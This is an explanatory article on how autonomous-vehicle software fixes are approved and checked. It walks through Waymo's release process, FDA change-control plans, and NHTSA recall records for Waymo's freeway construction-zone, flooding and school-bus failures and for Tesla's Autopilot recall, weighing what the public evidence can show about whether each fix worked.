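Waymo has different criteria for recorded failures, classes of failures and regressions. For a recorded failure, staff investigate the root cause and estimate the worst harm it could plausibly lead to. The work is complete when every relevant bug has reached an "appropriate disposition", which may mean removing the cause or accepting a small risk. For a class of failures, such as breaking a traffic rule, Waymo sets minimum scores on groups of test scenes. For priority rules, it also compares the expected rate of violations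 per mile, or the success rate per encounter, with a target. To catch regressions, it compares a new release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases. It also sets target rates for improper stops and stranded cars, which would matter if an update made the Driver wait behind parked buses.

Waymo sets or reconfirms these targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results. Each method has an owner who reports on the new version, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve it. The Board can attach conditions, such as a limit on the fleet's total mileage, a gradual introduction in each city, or a ban on driving in dense fog. Staff then monitor whether the cars perform as predicted.

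Waymo makes the final decision by judgement, because it has no formula that combines the twelve results into one measure of risk. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion takes precedence over the others, but that a single event has blocked a release in the past. They don't publish the targets, so an outsider can't tell how many encounters with a school bus Waymo would require after a repair, or how many failures it would accept. The evaluation also uses data from earlier versions when Waymo considers it still relevant. The calculations for replaced systems showed that even a small doubt that the new version is at least as good can greatly reduce the value of such data.

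### A test agreed before the retraining

Medical devices also contain trained models that their makers want to update. In the US, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain three parts:

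- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them
- an assessment of their impact

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

For the delivery robot, the engineer might write that she will retrain the signal network on additional bus clips without changing its design. The new version would then have to handle 6,000 new encounters without a failure, with low sun as often as in real use, and its performance at pedestrian crossings could not drop by more than a stated amount. The impact assessment would cover risks such as needless stops behind parked buses. If the new version failed on its 5,000th encounter, she could not then lower the requirement to 4,999.

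Waymo also sets its targets in advance, but its own staff approve them. Under the FDA's approach, an outside reviewer examines the method before the manufacturer knows how the retrained model will perform. That review is useful only if the test resembles real use.

The plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. The guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the robot's failure had an unexpected cause, such as a camera that needed replacing, the engineer might have to go back to the regulator. The guidance is also not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. US carmakers don't need this kind of federal approval before updating driving software, and recall law applies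 only once a safety defect or a breach of the standards has been found.

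## What recall records show about fixes to driving software

A US carmaker that finds a safety defect in its driving software has to report it. These public reports show what the company believes went wrong, what it changed and, in some cases, how the failure came back. They contain much less about whether the fix worked.

### From defect report to recall query

A recall starts when a manufacturer files a Part 573 report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The report has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect and its cause, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report and replies with a letter that deals with the paperwork but doesn't assess the remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), for example, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because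 the company had not yet described a final remedy.

The manufacturer must then send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), another letter to Waymo. For example, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles in Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall as remedied, or 98.8%. A vehicle counts as remedied once it has the update, so an ineffective update could reach the same percentage.

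If failures continue after a remedy, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy worked. It opened one into the Autopilot recall in April 2024. In November 2026 it opened another into Waymo's school bus recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The Part 573 form has no field for whether the manufacturer changed hand-written code, network weights or both. It also has no field for exposure, so a reader learns that a car failed six times but not how many times it could have failed. It does have a field for the cause, but Waymo left it empty in its 2026 reports on construction zones and flooded roads.

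### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that on 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of freeway closures.

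On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking the neighbouring lane as closed and entered lanes under construction. A passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month said the car sped up despite the signs and lights, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The April measures may have worked as intended without preventing the May entries. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, while in the Bay Area they passed between cones from the next lane. Both are the same class of failure, but measures focused on planned ramp closures could prevent the first kind and not the second. It is unclear from the report whether Waymo knew of the Bay Area closures beforehand.

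Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. Its report names two faults: the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different repairs, and the report doesn't match them to particular entries.

In the first version of the report, which NHTSA published in June, Waymo promised additional operating procedures and software to keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was already in one. According to the more specific July version, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Better recognition probably required retraining, because Waymo's cars use learned networks to interpret sensor data. A programmer could have written the speed reduction as a rule, and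 the new priorities could have come from either method. Waymo also changed its operations and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

The company began installing the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. It did not report how many construction zones the new version had handled by then, in simulation or on the road. It also did not mention regressions, although a car that now gives construction zones more priority might respond less well to other hazards it used to avoid.

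### The entries in autumn

In November, Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over how they handle closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. In one case, three cars drove into a freeway construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, dates this to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

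On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It stressed that the latest entries happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, CBS News reported. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too.

These entries are strong evidence that the June remedy did not remove the whole failure class, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. Waymo's report lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the new recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars passed the same number of closed lanes in both periods, the remedy made little difference, but if they passed ten times as many in the autumn, the rate of entries fell by more than 90%. Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars passed in either period, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period.

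The entries were also clustered, with all 13 in the spring falling on three days and seven of those on a single day. Cars that meet the same badly marked closure on the same day are likely to make the same mistake, so the 13 entries may represent only a few different situations. One unusual closure could produce several entries, and a month without one could produce none, even if nobody changed the software.

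The reported autumn count starts on 1 October, more than three months after Waymo resumed freeway driving. If its cars entered no closed lanes during the summer, the remedy would have looked successful at the end of September.

The remedy may also have corrected the faults behind the spring entries, with different faults causing the autumn ones. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal, and was still working on a remedy in late November. Without a stated cause for either group of entries, nobody outside the company can tell whether the first remedy was incomplete or a new fault appeared.

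A separate incident on 6 November shows that the wording of a remedy can matter. A Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. None of the accounts places this incident in a construction zone, so the fix could have worked exactly as described without affecting what the car did.

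### Keeping cars away from floods

Waymo's flooded-road recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. WPXI reported in *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio and that crews recovered it four days later.

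More training on recognising water would probably not have helped this car, because it recognised the water and then slowed down instead of stopping. The delivery robot can fail in a similar way if it detects the bus signal but sets off too soon. Waymo's description of the defect is unusually useful because it shows that the error came after detection, although it doesn't explain why the car didn't stop.

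On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain (the roads, weather, speeds and times in which it lets the system run). It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. According to the report, this is an interim remedy and Waymo is developing the final one.

Narrowing the domain makes a vehicle meet the hazard less often but doesn't change how it behaves when it does. Suppose the fleet of delivery robots meets 10,000 signalling buses a week and drives past one in 2,000. The company can expect five failures a week. If it keeps the robots off most bus routes and they meet only 200 signalling buses a week, it can expect one failure every ten weeks. The streets are safer, but the failure rate per bus is unchanged, and the company now gathers evidence about that failure 50 times more slowly.

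Such a restriction can be a good emergency measure because engineers can apply it quickly and check it without understanding the network. How well it works depends on what the company has to know in advance. Anyone can see whether a car is on a freeway, but keeping cars off roads that are about to flood depends on forecasts and maps, which may be wrong about a particular street.

The flood restrictions do not seem to have been enough. CBS News reported that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Some of those streets may have fallen outside the recall, which covers only higher-speed roads. WPXI also reported that someone had to pull a car from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, more than two weeks before the first event in Waymo's report. The recall's narrow definition might also explain why that event is missing from the report.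 A company that defines a defect by speed limit can truthfully report a remedy for it while its cars still drive into water on other roads.

NHTSA asked in May for a description of the final remedy, and Waymo does not appear to have filed one since. The flooding recall therefore offers no evidence yet about whether a software change can remove this failure.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues that temporary restrictions are hard to rely on. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists the construction zones, the floods and the school buses as three problems where Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. He says this happens because nobody can track every hazard on real roads as it arises, which fits the Phoenix and Bay Area entries well. He also asks whether Waymo's use of end-to-end machine learning makes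 its fixes less reliable, but the recall reports can't be used to check this because they don't identify what Waymo changed.

### Tesla's warnings to drivers

Tesla's recall of Autopilot, which controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane while the driver supervises, followed a much larger investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) examined 956 crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. It analyzed the other 467 and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

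The remedy, which Tesla began sending to cars in December 2023, addressed how drivers use Autopilot, not how the system steers. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the changes included larger warnings, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, stricter requirements away from highways, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Most of these sound like ordinary hand-written rules, so the recall is poor evidence about retraining, but it shows how a regulator investigates a fix.

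By April 2024, NHTSA had identified at least 20 crashes involving cars that had the update. The table compares them with the crashes from the earlier investigation.

| Type of crash | Earlier investigation | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in front of it | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver accidentally overrode the system | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Low grip, such as on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

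The proportions are almost identical, as they would be if the update had changed nothing or had prevented half of each type of crash. Even if it had halved only the frontal crashes, nine or more of the next 20 crashes would still be frontal about 10% of the time. The counts also cover periods of different lengths, and neither comes with the number of miles driven on Autopilot. The 20 crashes show that these types of crash continued, but not whether they became less common.

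NHTSA's own tests provide more direct evidence. The agency compared cars with and without the update while the camera was obscured, and could not identify a difference in when driver warnings began. This comparison doesn't depend on crash or mileage counts, because the testers created the situation themselves. It covers only that situation, so the warnings may have improved when the camera had a clear view.

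NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the recall query, describes two further problems. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. A car might count as remedied in the quarterly reports while running without that part. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but were not part of the recall. Even if the crash rate had fallen, it would have been hard to tell which update was responsible.

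NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the query. It is still unclear whether the remedy worked, long after nearly every car received the update, though an open query isn't a finding that the remedy failed.

### Recalls with no reported repeat

These cases attracted attention because the failures came back or the remedy looked doubtful, so they are a biased sample for judging how often fixes fail. Fixes that worked before a recall became necessary rarely appear in public records. Koopman cites three quick fixes that were followed by further incidents, but if Waymo made 30 quick fixes and the other 27 worked, the recall records would look much the same. He suspects that there may be other failed fixes that never made the news. The records can't confirm either possibility because they don't include the total number of fixes.

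Waymo's three earliest recalls may be examples of successful repairs. According to Roads & Bridges, they concerned towed vehicles and low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. The article mentions no repeats, but it only lists the recalls and doesn't follow up on them.

The absence of reported repeats is probably more informative for collisions with gates and poles than for driving into closed lanes. A car that hits a gate or a pole usually leaves damage, and a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report many crashes involving automated driving. If a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, the incident may become known only if the company, a passenger or the police report it. A fall in reported entries into closed lanes could therefore mean that the cars improved or that fewer people noticed.

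It is too soon to judge whether the fix in Waymo's other November recall worked. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but a collision occurred after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. The situation must be rare, so a few weeks without another such collision would be likely even if the update had done nothing.

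The recall reports contain no count of encounters. With one, a record of no collisions after the recall could be evidence that the fix worked, because the rule of three would give an upper bound on the collision rate to compare with the rate before the recall.

The California DMV is in a better position to get such figures. It will keep its freeway ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can count both the closed lanes its cars encounter and the mistakes they make. The DMV has not announced how many closed lanes the cars would have to handle, or how many mistakes it would accept.

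## Waymo's school bus fix, followed for a year

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Outsiders can follow this failure more closely than the entries into closed freeway lanes, because many of the buses carry cameras that record illegal passes independently of Waymo. The school district in Austin, Texas, installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The rule is also clear, since every US state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

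### An update that made cars set off too soon

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

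Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its cars already had features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

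By Waymo's account this was a regression, because the behaviour appeared only with the August release. The case resembles that of the delivery robot, whose written threshold of 0.8 no longer suits its retrained network. An engineer who compared the old and new versions of the feature for priority vehicles might have found no difference, because the change was in the prediction it received. Waymo's pre-release tests either didn't include a scene that triggered the fault or didn't reveal the fault when it occurred. More training on recognising stop arms would not have corrected the fault, because these cars had already stopped or begun to stop.

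### A hotfix first, then a recall

The first event that Waymo attributes to this fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm retracted. Waymo noticed the event while monitoring its fleet and does not say whether it was the Atlanta incident. In October, its engineers identified the fault while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. Waymo then validated the hotfix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

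According to Waymo, the hotfix stops the system from prioritizing moving out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a signalling school bus. Waymo does not state in the filing whether it changed a written rule, retrained a network or did both. It could have added a rule that forbids the car to clear the way while a bus signal is active, or retrained a network with a penalty for setting off too soon. Its engineers could have checked a rule by reading it, but a retrained network only by testing it, and Waymo has not published how many tests it ran or how the cars performed. The same release also included other changes to behaviour around school buses, so even a clear improvement would not show which change was responsible.

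In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe in detail every relevant design change since March 2020 and any it might introduce in the next 120 days. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

A week after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, NHTSA's defects office emailed to ask whether the company had a suitable fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company had publicly agreed to the recall by 5 December, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it did not change how they drove.

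### Which incidents came after the fix

The Austin Independent School District told Waymo in a letter dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

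Those five violations are weaker evidence than the letter suggests. Waymo installed the hotfix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have been running the old software. The district learned of three of the 19 violations only after 18 November, but they may have happened earlier. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version involved in each incident, which would show whether the car had the hotfix, but neither Waymo nor the district has published it.

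The count kept rising after the installation. The district had counted 20 violations by 1 December and 24 by mid-January. Atlanta's schools reported six violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). By January they had recorded nine, according to Education Week (2026).

The number in Waymo's recall report is smaller because it includes only citations that the company had linked to the August fault.

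| Tally | Period | Relation to the hotfix |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations that Waymo linked to the August fault | 25 September to 14 November | All before installation finished |
| 19 violations in Austin, whatever the cause | Start of the school year to 20 November | The district knew of 16 by 18 November |
| 5 of those 19 | After Waymo's letter of 5 November | Possibly all in cars without the hotfix |
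| 5 more violations in Austin | Reported from 20 November to mid-January | Probably most in cars with the hotfix |
| 6 violations in Atlanta | May to 11 November | All before installation finished |
| 3 more violations in Atlanta | Reported by January | Dates not published |

When Waymo filed its report, Austin alone had counted 20 violations, so Waymo's 12 left out at least eight of them. Waymo may not have finished analysing those eight, or they may have had another cause. Its account of the October analysis mentions an "increased" rate, which suggests that its cars were already passing some school buses before the August release, for some other reason. Atlanta's tally starts in May, three months before that release. If any of Atlanta's incidents happened before the release, the August fault didn't cause them, and a hotfix for that fault might not prevent others like them.

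The Austin figures can't show whether the hotfix helped. The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week, or 19 in about 13 weeks. Another five came to light in the eight weeks to mid-January. If schools were closed for about three of those weeks, that is one violation per week of school. An unchanged fleet that met the same number of buses each week would have five or fewer violations in that period about 31% of the time. The figures are also compatible with a hotfix that halved the rate.

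### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff did everything Waymo asked. He said Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards.

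A session like this can produce recordings that are hard to collect in traffic. Testers can record the lights and stop arm of each bus from many distances and angles, and repeat any view the software misreads. These recordings would help most with failures to recognise a signal. The August fault arose at a later step, when the software calculated that the car was blocking another vehicle. To reproduce it, the testers would have needed to stage moving traffic around the bus, and the published account doesn't mention whether they did. A parking lot also lacks most of the conditions at a morning bus stop, such as oncoming lanes, impatient drivers and children crossing.

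Testing only seven buses also limits the evidence. Even if the cars handled every test correctly and the seven were a random sample of the district's 519 buses, the 95% upper bound on the share of buses that could still trigger a failure would be about 35%.

The later violations don't show that the session was useless, because the recordings couldn't affect cars on the road until Waymo used them in a new release. It is not known whether Waymo did this, or which software the cars were running at the time of the violations.

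### A correct stop and a wrong answer

The best-documented incident after the hotfix happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on an undivided street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

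Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the software. After a fourth vehicle had passed, the assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, the vehicle behind it followed, and there were no collisions.

The hotfix may have worked as Waymo described and still not prevented this incident. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved off to clear the way for another vehicle. It stopped, waited and set off only after a person gave it the wrong information. Even with one cause removed, Waymo's cars could still pass a signalling bus for another reason.

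Several things may have contributed, and each needs a different repair. The software apparently couldn't confirm on its own that the signals were active, even in good light, so more training on school buses might reduce how often it has to ask. The assistant gave a wrong answer, which may call for clearer video or better instructions. The system also acted on a single answer, so Waymo could write code that keeps the car stopped until a second person agrees or the stop arm retracts, although the car might then wait a long time beside a bus with a broken arm.

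Even if the network improves, mistakes by remote assistants limit how reliable the whole system can be. Suppose a car asks for help at one in ten stopped buses, and assistants wrongly answer "No" once in 1,000 times. Wrong answers would then cause the car to pass one stopped bus in 10,000. A simulator that always supplied the correct answer would not reveal these failures. In December, several weeks before this incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistants at stopped school buses.

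The NTSB also mentions an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, but gives no cause. It was still investigating these and the other Austin incidents when it published its account in March.

### Three answers to whether it was fixed

The hotfix probably stopped the recorded failures that Waymo traced to the August release. Waymo identified a specific fault, changed the behaviour that followed from it and reports successful validation. An updated car would probably wait in the scene where a car had slowed to 5 miles per hour and driven on. Outsiders can't confirm this, because Waymo has published neither a replay of that scene nor the validation results.

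The 12 January incident happened eight weeks after every affected car had the hotfix. Although its cause was probably new, it shows that the hotfix had not removed the whole class of failure.

The hotfix may have broken something else. Waymo had good reason to give its cars the features for priority vehicles, and a car that now stays put beside a school bus might also stay put when an ambulance needs to get through. Waymo's description doesn't cover how the new software handles such a conflict, and the company has not published any test of it. This risk deserves its own test because the school bus failure itself began as an unintended effect of a change to predictions.

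### Human drivers and repeat offences

The district's cameras also record human drivers, who are far more numerous. Before it worked with its camera company, Austin had 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year. It now has a little over 7,000, and Hafezizadeh credits a fall in repeat offenders. If most people stop offending after a ticket, Waymo, with 24 violations in half a school year, seems to have reoffended unusually often for a single driver.

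But a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. Suppose a driver illegally passes one stopped bus in 500, and a ticket doesn't change her behaviour. If she meets 100 stopped buses in the following year, she has about an 82% chance of passing none of them illegally. A fleet with the same violation rate that meets 10,000 stopped buses can expect 20 violations. To the district, the driver would seem to have reformed and the fleet would not, although neither has improved.

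A fairer comparison accounts for how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. At 7,000 illegal passes a year, Austin would record about 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's 24 are roughly 0.7% of those. Waymo's cars did better per encounter than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Nobody has published that share. It could be larger than Waymo's share of the cars in Austin, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than most private cars.

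Waymo's own comparison has the same gap. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), but he gave no rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers. He also cited Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is a strong claim about general safety but doesn't show whether the cars now wait for school buses.

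The comparison with repeat offenders is still a useful standard for the company. A human driver who gets a ticket can correct only their own driving, whereas Waymo can use one recorded violation to correct thousands of cars. So it is reasonable to expect a fleet's failure rate to fall after the first few tickets, even though its total number of tickets can't be compared with one person's. But Waymo can also spread a new fault to thousands of cars with one release, as it did in September.

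### The investigation into the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from Austin, but NHTSA has kept the total confidential. The agency wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

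The public tallies contain no such majority. By 18 November 2025, Austin knew of 16 violations and Atlanta had recorded six, for a total of 22. By January, the two districts had reported only 11 more. NHTSA must therefore have either included incidents missing from these tallies, such as later violations or events Waymo reported itself, or left out some of the earlier ones.

A majority of incidents occurring after the fix also doesn't mean that the failure became more common. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, while the period since then includes more than 30 weeks of school. If NHTSA counted 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from about 2.2 a week to no more than 0.8. The true improvement would be larger if the fleet grew or if people reported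 incidents more often once they knew about the investigation.

Waymo responded that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If this is accurate and complete, it is much better evidence than the record from the few weeks after the hotfix. The period since March includes at least 15 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. If violations in Austin had continued at one a week, the chance of seeing none in 15 weeks by luck alone would be less than one in a million.

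An end to the citations would not show that the November hotfix worked. If the last citation came in March, the cars kept passing buses for about four months after the hotfix. Waymo may have stopped the failures with later software, with better instructions for its remote assistants, or by keeping its cars away from buses, as it tried to keep them away from floods. Citations also undercount violations, because an officer or a camera has to record each one and an authority has to pursue it. In Austin, where every bus has a camera, a long period without citations is stronger evidence that the failures have stopped than it would be in a city with few cameras.

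Waymo has said it will answer NHTSA's questions and welcomes further discussion of recall procedures for software that is updated over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. Those procedures are awkward in this case because NHTSA is investigating a remedy from November 2025, and the cars have probably received many updates since. NHTSA could find both that the remedy was inadequate and that the cars now wait for school buses.

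To judge either, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered. In December 2025, it told Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered one. A single total per vehicle would not be enough to compare software versions, because most of the cars ran several. Waymo would have to divide the encounters by date or version, and include the buses that its software failed to recognise.
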